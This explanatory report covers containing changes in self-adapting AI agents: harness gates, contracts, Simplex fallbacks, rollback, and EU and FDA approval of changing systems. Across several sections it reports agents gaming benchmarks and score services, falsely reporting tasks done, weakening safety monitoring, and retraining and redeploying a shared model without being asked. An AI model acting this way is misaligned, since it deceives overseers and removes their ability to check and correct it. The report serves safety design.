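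Processors attach at eight points in the agent's loop, and each point has a rule about what they may alter there.

| Point in the loop | What a processor may alter | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | The system prompt | Add the current return period |
| Start of a step | The record of earlier steps | Remove old messages |
| Before the model runs | The last user message, plus one added message | Ask the model to check the order number |
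| After the model runs | The response and the proposed tool calls | Delete a duplicate refund |
| Before a tool runs | The tool's input and an approval flag | Hold a large refund for approval |
| After a tool runs | The tool's result | Convert the courier's date format |
| End of a step | Nothing | Count the steps so far |
| End of the task | Nothing | Log the outcome |

The program that runs the loop enforces these rules each time a processor finishes, and raises an error if the processor has changed something it isn't allowed to change. Other rules fix the order of processors and prevent conflicting duplicates.

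### One edit, from failure to acceptance

A four-stage process proposes changes to the harness. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, runs all four stages, while another model does the tasks.

1. The Digester condenses the logs, which can contain about 10 million tokens in a round, into a short report on each task.
2. The Planner compares these reports with earlier rounds and lists what keeps failing and which kinds of change the system has not yet tried.
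3. The Evolver writes candidate changes. Each comes with a statement of the evidence for it, the files it changes, and the tasks it should fix or might break.
4. The Critic compares these statements with the logs and ranks or rejects the candidates.

A fixed program then makes the final decision. It checks that the statement is complete, that the configuration is valid and that any new code runs. Finally, it applies what Chen, Lu and colleagues call the seesaw constraint: a candidate must still solve every task that the agent has already solved.

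The paper follows one edit through all these stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was working on GAIA, a set of questions that often require web research. After nine rounds it solved 74.8% of them, down from a peak of 77.7%. In the logs, every attempt to read a Wikipedia page returned empty text, because the agent's browser could not load the site properly. Agents had struggled to reach sources since the first round, but no edit had yet changed a tool.

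The Evolver wrote a tool that fetches articles through Wikipedia's API. It tested the tool on one article and confirmed that the full text, 10,529 characters, reached the model. The same edit added a sentence to the prompt about when to use the tool, restored the settings from round 8, and removed a processor that had caused a regression. The Evolver predicted that the edit would fix five tasks, make two others more reliable and break none. The Critic preferred it to a rival edit that only restored the old settings, and the gate accepted it. The success rate rose to 79.6%, the largest gain of any round in that run, and five of those seven tasks began to pass.

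The next round's logs showed that the tool had found the missing information in most of the newly solved tasks, but that some answers had passed by exploiting regularities in the format that the benchmark's checking program accepted. The system later restricted the tool to tasks where a second source could confirm the result.

The type rules and the acceptance rule both worked as designed here, but they could not detect the problem because an acceptance rule that counts solved tasks also counts gamed answers as solved. The run's largest gain came from this edit, which changed a tool, the prompt and the settings together.

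### Average gains and a hidden decline

Chen, Lu and colleagues ran the system with three models on five benchmarks. The success rate improved in 14 of the 15 combinations, and the average gain was 14.5 points. The largest gain was 44 points, for a small model in a simulated household.

These figures are optimistic. They use the best score from each run, on the same tasks that guided the edits, and a task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. On software repairs, for example, GPT-5.4 peaked at 63.6% in round 3, a gain of 18.2 points, but two rounds later it had fallen to 50.9%, a gain of 5.4 points. The average includes the gain at the peak.

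GPT-5.4 on GAIA was the only combination that did not improve. Different questions there required conflicting behaviour. The score began at 73.8%, never rose above that, and ended at 49.5% after 15 rounds. Chen, Lu and colleagues call this stagnation, but the agent lost a third of its successes even though the rule it was under forbids losing any.

The explanation lies in how the rule counts. If the agent succeeds in a single attempt with probability $p$, the task counts as solved with probability

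$$1-(1-p)^2$$

Suppose an edit lowers $p$ from 90% to 70%. The agent fails three times as often, but the task still counts as solved 91% of the time. After a second edit lowers $p$ to 50%, the task still counts as solved 75% of the time. Each edit will probably pass, so damage can build up over several of them.

A strict version of the rule would also reject nearly every edit. Suppose 76 tasks count as solved, as at the start of the GAIA run, and each has a 5% chance of failing both attempts through bad luck. About 98% of harmless edits would then appear to lose at least one task. The settings in the paper's appendix allow for such noise by ignoring changes of up to 5% in the number of solved tasks in a single round.

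It is also unclear when the system applies the rule. One passage describes running the candidate before deciding whether to accept it. But the published algorithm runs only the current harness, and the Planner's instructions are to look for tasks that the last accepted edit broke. If the system finds broken tasks only after accepting an edit, the rule can prompt a repair but cannot prevent the damage.

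Small interactions caused the most visible regression, in a simulated telecom company's customer service. In each of five consecutive rounds, the system added a reminder to the instructions of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Compliance with the company's policy rose from 89.5% to 100% by round 4, then fell to 94.7% by round 6 as the reminders began to conflict. The Critic noticed that all five edits were of the same kind, but approved a sixth because most of the earlier predictions had come true. Compliance then fell to 80.7%. It recovered to 99.1% two rounds later, after the system replaced the reminders with a structural change.

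Chen, Lu and colleagues state that their design ensures "no regression, no unaudited edits" whatever mistakes the language model makes. Every accepted edit had a written record, which supports the claim of no unaudited edits. But their results contradict the claim of no regression, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that judging edits one at a time has this structural weakness.

### Separate variants for conflicting work

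The system handles mixed tasks through variant isolation. It keeps several versions of the harness and sends each task to the version with the best record on similar tasks. If an edit helps some tasks and harms others, the system applies it to a new variant and leaves the old one unchanged. It checks later edits to a variant only against the tasks that variant handles.

With this method, GPT-5.4 rose from 73.8% to 87.4% on GAIA over 15 rounds, and the final score was also the highest. The run used 25% fewer tokens than one with a single harness, partly because each edit needed testing on fewer tasks. The four-stage process mattered less. When a single agent did all the proposing, also with separate variants, the score was 86.4%, and the difference could be due to chance.

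This is the best evidence in the paper that modular design can contain a change. But some of the gain may not carry over to new questions, because Chen, Lu and colleagues scored the system on the same 103 tasks from which it learned which variant to use. They also tested the method fully with only one model and one benchmark. Within each variant, small losses can still build up unnoticed.

The shop could keep one variant for refunds and another for product advice. A mistaken lesson about refunds would then not affect the product advice, but a useful lesson about polite wording learned from refunds wouldn't carry over either. Neither variant would fully cover a message that asks about both.

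### Parts that fit can still interfere

Parts of an agent share the model's attention, a limited number of steps and a set of permissions, and a type check covers none of these. In Agentic Harness Engineering, for example, Lin and colleagues measured separate gains for the new memory, tools and middleware that add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the complete harness 53.3%. The memory, the middleware and the prompt each made the agent recheck its work, and together they used too many steps.

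Adding a tool can make an agent perform worse even when the tool works. In an experiment in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), a coding agent's success rate rose from 11.1% to 22.2% as its harness adapted. When the harness began with an extra tool for finding duplicated code, the rate fell to 9.3% instead, because the tool took steps and attention away from more useful habits.

Some parts of a harness help only when combined with others. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that, on its own, a ledger did not measurably improve a small model's score, but it did when the harness also had a file of learned lessons. A gate that tested the ledger alone would have rejected it. Testing parts separately can therefore reject useful ones as well as admit harmful ones.

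Permissions can combine harmfully too, as when two updates that were each safe on their own together gave Bob access to a bank account. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that when a forbidden result requires two capabilities at once, checking each part separately cannot rule out that result for the whole.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined how common this is by pairing 651 skills from a public registry in all 211,575 possible ways. Each skill had passed a check for dangerous combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the internet. An automatic scan flagged 22% of the pairs. People then reviewed a sample with help from two language models and judged about 18% of the flagged combinations to be real risks. The researchers estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky.

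A risky pair of skills does not always lead to harm, because the risk depends on the model as well as on the skills. When asked directly to download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 began to do so in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate comparison, compliance was highest with no skills installed, so the skills gave the model the means to act but did not make it more willing.

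### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers have long known that matching types are not enough, and one of their answers is the assume-guarantee contract. It states what a part may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. In the refund example of Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, the agent may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and it guarantees that it issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If $M$ is the set of things the part can do, $A$ the set of cases in which the assumption holds, and $G$ the set in which the guarantee holds, the part fulfils its contract when

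$$M \subseteq G \cup \overline{A}$$

Whatever the part does, either the guarantee holds or the assumption has already failed.

When parts have contracts, checking a new part on its own is enough if it assumes no more than the part it replaces and guarantees at least as much. The rest of the system then needs no new proof. The faster delivery lookup would fail this test because the old one guaranteed confirmed dates and the new one does not.

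Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, list four conditions for connecting two agents so that the second uses the first one's output:

- The output has a type that the second agent accepts.
- What the first agent guarantees, together with the rules for the handover, implies what the second assumes.
- The first agent is not allowed to do anything that the second agent's rules prohibit.
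- If the first agent makes an error and recovers, its state still satisfies the second agent's assumptions.

HarnessX's type checks correspond to the first condition. The telecom reminders all satisfied it, but conflicted in what they told the agent to do.

Language-model agents satisfy their contracts only some of the time, so engineers also have to combine the probabilities that each agent will do so. They usually multiply them, which assumes that the agents fail independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption in 18,000 runs with two agents. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the runs in which at least one failed. If each agent fails 39% of the time, both would fail in about 15% of runs if their failures were independent, but in about 37% with the measured overlap. A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor check on the first. Using a different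 model reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company did not clearly reduce it further.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also limit each reliability estimate to the tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents that produced it. This is a serious restriction for a system that changes its own model. In another HarnessX experiment, for example, training the model while the harness adapted raised peak scores on two benchmarks by an average of 4.7 points, but every part of the harness then had to work with a model that had changed since the last test.

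#### Contracts that check each action

Contracts are easier to apply to an agent's tool calls. Xiao and colleagues turn each contract into a small program that tracks the sequence of calls and checks every new call before it runs. If a contract requires approval before a refund and limits refunds to $42, the program blocks a $50 refund even after approval. It then reports the broken rule so that the agent can try something else. A separate analysis checks for contracts that cannot all hold at once.

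They tested this on simulated customer service in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No written rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98%. This matters for a self-adapting agent because the contracts keep working when the agent behind them changes. However, Xiao and colleagues did not test an agent that adapts, and the benchmark's rules were unusually easy to turn into contracts.

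Contracts of this kind cover only what a program can read from the tool calls and their results, so they can stop the shop's agent from paying too much but not from giving bad advice. In a test with hidden malicious instructions, most of the attacks that got past the contracts involved no harmful tool call, and some of these made the agent give a false answer.

Other recent designs offer guarantees of different strengths. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a contract covers the context, the input, the acceptable outcomes, a procedure for judging the agent's work, and the limits the agent must respect. The limits can have their own version number, so a company can tighten them without rewriting the rest. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) is stricter, because a tool call runs only if a checker accepts its proof of compliance. Such a proof is much easier to find than the one a Gödel machine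 needs, because it only has to show that one action respects a stated limit, not that a change is beneficial. The proof still depends on an accurate description of what each tool does.

### The Simplex architecture

A contract can block an action, but a system that has to keep running also needs an alternative action. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture provides one. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented an early version, and Sha summed up the principle in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw's 2008 University of Illinois dissertation describes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

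Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. A complex program that may contain errors sorts a list, and a simple program checks the result before anything uses it. If the check fails, a slow but proven method sorts the list instead. The output is always correct whatever the complex program does, even if a person replaces that program and sorts the list by hand.

For a moving system, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes three components. A high-performance controller normally acts, a simpler high-assurance controller can keep the system safe, and a decision module switches between them. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. If the system is in state $x$ and the complex controller proposes action $u$, the decision module allows the action only if the next state $f(x,u)$ is also in that set:

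$$f(x,u) \in R$$

The condition does not depend on how the complex controller chose its action, so engineers can replace that controller, or let it rewrite itself, without proving the system safe again. On the X-15, by contrast, the pilot had to remember to switch off the adaptive controller during a dive.

This protection works only if engineers can define danger in quantities that the decision module can measure, predict the next state well enough to switch in time, and provide a simple controller that works from every state in $R$. Because the module returns control once the system is safe and stable, it also needs a minimum dwell time or hysteresis to avoid switching back and forth.

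#### A fallback for a language-model agent

Simplex works best where a trusted program can already do a safe version of the job. *GURU* (2026) applies it to engineering and operations. It places learned agents above validated programs, such as those that calculate trajectories or steer aircraft away from collisions, and a rules engine decides between them. But no verified program can answer an arbitrary customer complaint. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) therefore calls it an open question whether such ideas transfer to language models. *ADMITBench* (2026), which evaluates language models' advice for industrial plants, uses the same separation but does not claim the same guarantees.

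The shop has several possible fallbacks, all of them less capable than its agent.

| Fallback | Where it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action and pass the case to a person | Cases that can wait | Staff can handle only so many cases |
| A fixed program | Simple requests, such as returning an unopened item within the return period | Most complaints do not fit its rules |
| Read-only mode, in which the agent answers but cannot act | When the main danger is a wrong payment | Wrong answers can still do harm |
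| The last approved version of the agent | When a recent change caused the fault | People have tested it but not verified it, and it probably shares the new version's blind spots |

For payments, the first option comes close to a real Simplex design. Suppose the agent may pay out at most $500 a day without approval. A payment program keeps the day's total $r$ and allows a refund of $x$ dollars only if $r + x \le 500$. Otherwise it sends the case to a supervisor. If the agent has no other way to pay, unapproved refunds cannot exceed $500 a day, however it rewrites its notes, tools and workflow. The check must run before the payment because a fallback cannot recover money that a customer has already spent.

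The guarantee is also narrow, because the agent could still refund $500 to the wrong people every day. The shop can add a limit of one refund per order, but it cannot write a similar formula for whether a reply is fair or an explanation is correct.

### EvoFSM: restricting the kinds of edit

Designers can also limit the changes themselves. *EvoFSM* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, January 2026) represents a research agent as a finite-state machine, a set of named states with rules for moving between them. The agent might search, read pages and analyse them, returning to the search if it lacks evidence. After an unsatisfactory answer, the system may change the machine in only four ways: add a state, delete a state, change a rule for moving between states, or revise the instructions of one state. It allows at most ten states and three rounds of revision per question.

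In one example, the agent had to find the environmental effects of the Three Gorges Dam recorded in 2023 reports. It kept searching and reading general pages without finding them. The system added a state that checked each document's date and sent the agent back to search more precisely. The agent then found the right report.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compared these restricted edits with free rewriting of the agent's prompts. On DeepSearch, a set of difficult research questions, the agent scored 51% with restricted edits, 42% with free rewriting and 36% with a fixed machine. The nine-point lead over free rewriting could partly be chance, since the benchmark has only about 100 questions, but restricted edits also led by 3.2 to 5.0 points on four other benchmarks. The restriction did not reduce performance on these benchmarks and may have improved it by preventing endless loops.

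The experiment did not measure whether agents kept old abilities or stayed within their limits. One of the four operations, revising a state's instructions, is very broad because the new instructions can specify almost any behavior. The system uses a language model to check whether an answer needs improvement, so if the check misses an error, the system may store a faulty procedure as a success.

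An explicit state machine makes it easy to check whether every path to an action passes through a required step, although EvoFSM does not include this check. After each edit, the shop could remove the state "supervisor approval" from a copy of the diagram and look for any remaining path from the start to "large refund". If there is none, every route to a large refund passes through approval. A program can check ten states almost instantly. The result is reliable only if the agent cannot call the refund tool from any state other than "large refund".

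### Requirements for containing a change

Modular structure helps to contain a change, but the evidence supports several further requirements. Each makes the agent less free to adapt.

| Requirement | Evidence | Lost flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| State what each part may alter, and let a fixed program enforce it | HarnessX could add and remove parts without breaking the loop | Some useful changes, such as the Wikipedia edit, involve several parts and need wider approval |
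| Write down what parts assume about each other's behaviour | Every telecom reminder fitted its place, but together they cut compliance to 80.7% | The agent cannot freely change behaviour that other parts rely on |
| Test the assembled system repeatedly, against an old version as well as the latest one | One harness fell from 73.8% to 49.5% through edits that had passed the gate | Changes take longer to reach users |
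| Separate tasks that need conflicting behaviour | Separate variants ended at 87.4% on the same tasks | Lessons do not spread between variants |
| Check new skills together with those already installed | About 4% of pairs of individually safe skills were risky | The agent cannot use every safe skill, and most alarms are false |
| Check actions outside the parts that adapt | Contracts blocked 98% of forbidden tasks with both a stronger and a weaker model | The agent cannot make exceptions that the rules failed to foresee |
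| Provide a fallback that does not depend on the same model | Two copies of one model usually failed together | The fallback can do less, or takes up people's time |
| Renew the tests when the model changes | Rules in the prompt blocked 94% of forbidden tasks with one model and 45% with another | A better model cannot go into use immediately |

*AEROS* (2026) combines several of these in a design for robots. The robot can gain or replace skill modules, each with its own permissions, but a central program checks every action against the same physical limits. A new module can therefore add a way to pick up a box, but cannot raise the maximum force.

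The shop could divide its agent in the same way, letting it freely revise its wording and how it searches for information, because mistakes there are usually easy to correct. Changes to payments, access to customer records and the routes to a supervisor would need approval. The agent would then improve slowly in the areas where its mistakes do the most harm, even when it had found a better procedure.

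## What must the agent be unable to change, and can its changes be undone?

Requiring approval for changes to payments protects the online shop only if its customer-service agent cannot give that approval itself. The agent is often well placed to propose a change, because it has the full record of the case that went wrong, but its own approval would be a weak check. If it misread the courier's terms when it wrote a new rule, it will probably misread them again when it checks the rule.

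A change to the checking process can also do more damage than an ordinary mistake. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed changes are harmful and the checking process stops nine of them. If the one that gets through makes the process more lenient, so that it stops only half of the harmful changes, five will get through in every later 100 proposals.

Tayebati and colleagues separated the two powers in their replay gate. The agent only proposes rules, and the gate records the case, score and improvement that justified each rule it keeps. Chen and colleagues recommend that the system discard every candidate that lacks permission before ranking the others by usefulness. They also describe a scheme in which the person who grants authority sets a limit on its effects that no evidence from the agent can raise. Under this scheme, the shop's agent would keep the same daily limit even if its refunds earned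 a thousand five-star ratings.

### What the designs keep out of reach

| Part to protect | Where a design protects it | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and saved cases | The gate of Tayebati and colleagues; SafeCoEvo | The agent deletes the case about large refunds, and a change that skips the supervisor passes |
| Acceptance rule | The same gate; the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents | The agent lowers the pass mark for all later changes |
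| Permissions | The ceiling described by Chen and colleagues | The agent raises its own refund limit |
| Logs and saved versions | The gate's record of its decisions; SafeCoEvo's task records | Nobody can tell which change did the damage, or trust the copy they restore |
| Deployment path | Agentic Harness Engineering, where the agent cannot swap the model | A version that no gate has tested goes into service |

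An agent that cannot edit a test may still exploit it. Anthropic removed all the correct answers from the workspace of AI agents that were searching for better training methods. The agents had to send their predictions to a remote service, which returned only a score. They still found ways to raise the score without doing the intended work. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

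Logs should come from the tools that carry out the actions, since an agent's own account may be wrong. *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers interacted with live agents. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. The shop should therefore take its record of refunds from the payment program.

The system must also protect the labels that identify who wrote a piece of text. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which automatic reviewers recognised that an action was risky but approved it because the harness had presented an attacker's text to them as the user's request. Monitoring needs protection too. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

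The agent can know about these controls, and it may need to know which tools it can use and how to ask for more authority. The problem is write access, and it can be hard to find every place where the agent has it. Tayebati and colleagues assume that their agent will not try to get around the gate, for example by storing instructions somewhere else. The shop's agent could do this by accident if it wrote advice to itself in the comment field of a customer's order and read it the next time that customer complained. The comment would then work as a memory that no gate had checked.

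### SafeCoEvo's list of editable files

SafeCoEvo, the adaptive guardrail system, has an unusually explicit boundary. After each task, a separate "evolution agent" reads the record and may revise the contents of five kinds of file:

- general instructions for the working agent
- short lessons from past tasks
- skills
- lessons about which actions a user's request covers
- a policy on how to interpret the guard model's warnings

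The evolution agent may not add a sixth kind, or change the record or result of the finished task, the evaluator, the test data, the model's settings, the program code or the tools. It can write only to a folder called "candidate", so it cannot directly overwrite the files in use. Cheng and colleagues also instruct it to prefer no change when the evidence is weak, and to add a skill only after the same failure has occurred in three separate tasks.

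Each new lesson about past tasks or permissions must include a hash of the task record behind it. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. If someone later alters the record, its hash will no longer match the one in the lesson.

These rules limit where the agent can write, but they don't ensure that what it writes is correct. The validation tool that the evolution agent must call checks only an edit's structure and does not rerun any tasks. On 200 new tasks that involved attacks, unsafe outcomes fell from 20% to zero after the agent had edited the files. On 100 new tasks from a general safety benchmark, they rose from 17% to 23%. That rise is only six tasks and may be due to chance, but the rules would not have prevented a real increase.

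The policy on the guard's warnings is the most sensitive of the five files. A bad edit could lead the working agent to take warnings less seriously, even though the guard had not changed. The instructions forbid lessons about evading safety mechanisms, but a model can fail to follow them.

### A coding agent that replaced its own model

A company can easily leave the deployment path open to an agent, because software maintenance often requires that access. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 paper from the AI security company Irregular, tested what an agent might do with it. The test used an open-weights model, which anyone can download, run on their own servers and modify.

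One copy of the model powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same stored file. The application translated ordinary requests into "kelp", a query language that Irregular had invented for the experiment. The application initially scored 0% on held-out queries, so any improvement had to come from the agent's work.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The request did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, local tests, training tools, the model's weights and the deployment path. It identified the shared model as the source of the errors, trained it further and deployed the new version. This replaced the model used by the application and by all future copies of the agent.

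Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to training tools and the weights, and less likely when the application itself offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the full update. Irregular also found that an updated model could learn sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source. In another demonstration, the model stopped refusing something it had learned to refuse. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the model.

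Training a model and deploying a new version are both ordinary engineering steps, and the agent could do both. But nobody had decided that one repair to one application should change the model for everyone. A permission system that checked each step separately could have allowed both. Irregular therefore recommends controlling whether the task includes changing the model, and how people evaluate and approve the result. For example, a company could let the agent train a copy but give only a separate service the credentials to replace the live model.

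Taking away an agent's training tools may not stop it from changing its live weights if it can still write to the file that holds them. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an open 27-billion-parameter model that edits its own weights without any training.

The experiment is good evidence that an agent may replace the model without being told to. But it gave the agent all the tools it needed to do so, and companies may keep those tools separate, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in companies.

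### How to reverse a change

Undoing a change depends on records the system made before anything went wrong. With every change, it should save a new version of its whole state and keep the old one. It also needs to store the sources of each item, as SafeCoEvo's hashes do for lessons. To repair a fault, operators have to trace a bad item to everything the agent made from it. A program can do this by searching for items that list the bad one as a source, then for items that list those, and so on.

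Deciding what counts as a source is hard. Suppose a store holds 1,000 notes, one of them false, and the agent reads ten notes at random whenever it writes a new one. If each new note lists all ten as sources, about six notes will trace back to the false one after 200 additions, counting the original. After 500 additions, more than 40 will, though many of them may have taken nothing from it. The agent could instead list only the notes it relied on, but it may be wrong about which ones influenced it.

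With these records, an operator can reverse a bad change in six steps:

1. **Freeze.** Stop the agent from using the suspect item and from committing new changes, but don't delete anything yet. Chen and colleagues advise saving the chain of sources first, because deletion can destroy the evidence of what else needs repair.
2. **Trace.** List everything that came from the item, including summaries, search indexes, skills, permissions, saved plans and messages.
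3. **Choose between rollback and repair.** Rollback is quick but also discards good changes. Repairing items one at a time keeps the good changes but may miss a bad one.
4. **Rebuild.** Make new versions of the affected items from sources that are still sound.
5. **Test.** Repeat the situation that exposed the fault, and repeat it again after the agent has resumed learning.
6. **Report the gaps.** Record which copies nobody could inspect.

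#### Example: a false note about lost parcels

The shop's courier allows 30 days to claim for a lost parcel. On 2 March, the customer-service agent misreads a message and saves a note that the limit is 7 days. On 5 March, it uses the note to write a skill that rejects later claims. On 9 March, the shop's finance agent copies the limit into its own memory and starts writing off parcels after a week. On 12 March, a customer asks about a parcel that went missing on 1 March, and the customer-service agent emails her that it is too late to claim. A supervisor discovers the error on 20 March.

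Deleting the note would not fix the skill, which has the number 7 in its code. Restoring the version from 1 March would remove both but would leave the finance agent's memory unchanged, and that agent might later pass the false limit back. The error could also return if a scheduled memory clean-up processes the transcript from 2 March again and produces the same false limit.

| What the error reached | Repair inside the system | What remains to be done outside it |
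|---|---|---|
| The note | Correct the limit and mark the old transcript as misread | Nothing |
| The skill | Disable it, rebuild it with the 30-day limit and test it | Find and reopen the claims it rejected between 5 and 20 March |
| The finance agent's memory | Correct it separately and check what that agent derived from it | Claim for the parcels it wrote off, if there is still time |
| The email | Add a correction to the customer's file | Write to the customer and file her claim by 31 March |

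### Little evidence on derived state

Research has focused on earlier stages of the problem than undoing changes. In their survey, Chen and colleagues compared 12 groups of evaluations and found that 11 directly tested whether stored items influence later behaviour. None directly tested rollback or verified deletion, though three tested one or both in part. The 12 groups are a selection and do not represent the whole field, but the survey also describes the wider evidence on repairing derived items as sparse.

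It is harder to show that a repair works than that an attack does, because one successful path proves the attack, while the repair has to cover every place from which the influence could return. In one attack that Chen and colleagues cite, a skill survived after the record it came from had been deleted. In the tests of SafeEvolve, the guardrail for skills, agents no longer retrieved an unsafe skill after the system had retired it, but the tests did not follow everything the agents had already derived from such skills, so some of their influence may have remained.

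Chen and colleagues conclude that a claim of recovery should cover only the derived items that people found and tested. The shop could honestly report that it had repaired both agents but could not check whether a supplier's agent had also stored the false limit.

### Undoing effects in the world

Rollback could return the shop's agent to its state on 1 March, but the customer would still believe the email. The shop can only compensate by sending another email and filing her claim, which it has 11 days left to do. If the supervisor had discovered the error in April, the courier would have refused the claim and the shop would have had to cover the loss. Other effects, such as the disclosure of private data, may be impossible to reverse.

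Rollback can cause new harm. If operators restore the agent's memory to its state on 1 March and it has no record of refunds paid since then, the agent may pay them again. The history of payments and messages must therefore stay outside the state that operators restore, and the agent must check it before acting.

A similar problem arises when a payment request gets no answer, because the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through. Chen and colleagues describe a system called AID-Guard that keeps the original authorisation reserved while the outcome is unknown. It allows another attempt only after confirming that the first had no effect and can no longer take effect.

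The shop could also hold emails for an hour before sending them. This would help with mistakes that someone notices within the hour, but the supervisor in the example found the error eight days after the email was sent. An email, like a payment, can't be taken back, so it needs to be checked before it is sent.

Customers also need a way to challenge a decision, since they may be the first to notice an error. Chen and colleagues propose a procedure that suspends the disputed item, attaches the correction, reviews the repair and gives the user a visible answer. None of the 12 groups of evaluations tested such a procedure.

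### Does a fixed core hold the agent back?

An agent that cannot change its tests or its method of improvement may be limited in how far it can improve. According to AlphaSignal's *When AI agents learn to engineer themselves*, the Darwin Gödel Machine's self-improvement did not extend easily beyond coding because its central improvement mechanism stayed partly fixed. Researchers at Meta then developed Hyperagents, which combine the agent that does the task and the agent that modifies it in one editable program. A hyperagent can rewrite how it evaluates and improves itself. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) also removes the separation between these two agents and lets the agent edit its entire codebase. By contrast, an agent that can edit only text files cannot repair a fault in the code that decides when to load them.

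A fixed core may also become outdated. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, but a saved test still requires the agent to accept a return on day 20. The gate will then reject every update that teaches the agent the new policy.

But people can still change a core that the agent cannot. The agent can report that the test conflicts with the new policy. A member of staff can then check the policy, correct the test and save it as a new version. This is slower than letting the agent edit the test, but the agent might otherwise "correct" a test that had caught a real mistake.

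Separate control of the tests also makes progress easier to judge. If an agent and its evaluator change together, a higher score may mean only that the test has become easier. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend saving versions of both and using a fixed set of safety tests to compare them. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* identifies independent validation as a central constraint on such systems. AlphaSignal describes a similar separation in Hyperagents, where a system outside the individual agent chooses agents from a pool, lets them modify themselves and evaluates the results.

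The objection is stronger in a research laboratory, where an isolated agent can fail without doing much harm and a better method of improvement may be the whole aim. The shop has less to gain from an agent that can rewrite its own tests, but reviewing test changes still causes delays. If the return period changes on Monday and the test takes a week to review, customers may get wrong answers for a week. The shop can avoid most of this delay by requiring whoever changes a policy to update its tests at the same time.

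## How do companies and regulators approve a system that keeps changing?

Most product approvals cover one version. If the manufacturer changes the product enough, it has to apply again, so a system that changed every day could need a new approval each time. Some regulators therefore approve a range of future changes in advance. The manufacturer describes what may change, what must stay fixed and how it will test each change. If the regulator accepts this plan along with the first version, later changes within the range need no new application.

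### The EU's exemption for planned changes

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system, such as one that sorts emergency patients by urgency, to undergo a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. Sysart, a guide to complying with the Act, recommends checking every model update and prompt change against this definition.

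The EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning, which *Recital 128* describes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them during the conformity assessment.

Whether an agent that writes its own tools can qualify depends on what "determined in advance" means. If the provider has to describe each change, the agent cannot qualify, because nobody knows which tools it will write. If describing the limits is enough, the provider could specify that new tools may only read data, must run in isolation and must pass a fixed set of tests. The Act gives this broader reading some support, since the technical documentation must cover both the changes and how the provider will ensure continued compliance.

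Even so, the exemption covers only changes in *how* a system carries out its functions. A tool that converts laboratory results into standard units qualifies. A tool that orders a blood test adds a new function, so it would probably need a new assessment on either reading. The recital also gives a change of software architecture as an example of what can make a system legally new, which is a problem for agents that reorganise their own workflow.

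Regulators have had few chances to settle these questions. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, which were due to apply from August 2026. In negotiations, the Council and the Parliament supported new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models raise a similar question about when a modified model becomes a new one. Regulators could compare the two models' overall scores, compare their answers one by one, or use a proxy such as the amount of extra training. Comparing individual answers reveals more than comparing scores. Two versions that each answer 90% of questions correctly may make different mistakes, leaving up to 20% of questions that only one version gets right. A proxy based on training would miss most self-adaptation, because an agent can rewrite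 its notes and tools without any training.

### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed version of advance approval. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can have future changes authorised together with the device. The maker can then carry out preapproved modifications without seeking a separate authorisation for each significant one, according to the law firm Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

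A plan has three parts:

- **The planned modifications.** The maker lists specific changes and states whether people or software will install them, and whether every device will get the same change or each will adapt to its own site.
- **The method.** The maker describes the data it will use, how it will retrain the system, which tests each change must pass and how it will release updates.
- **The impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

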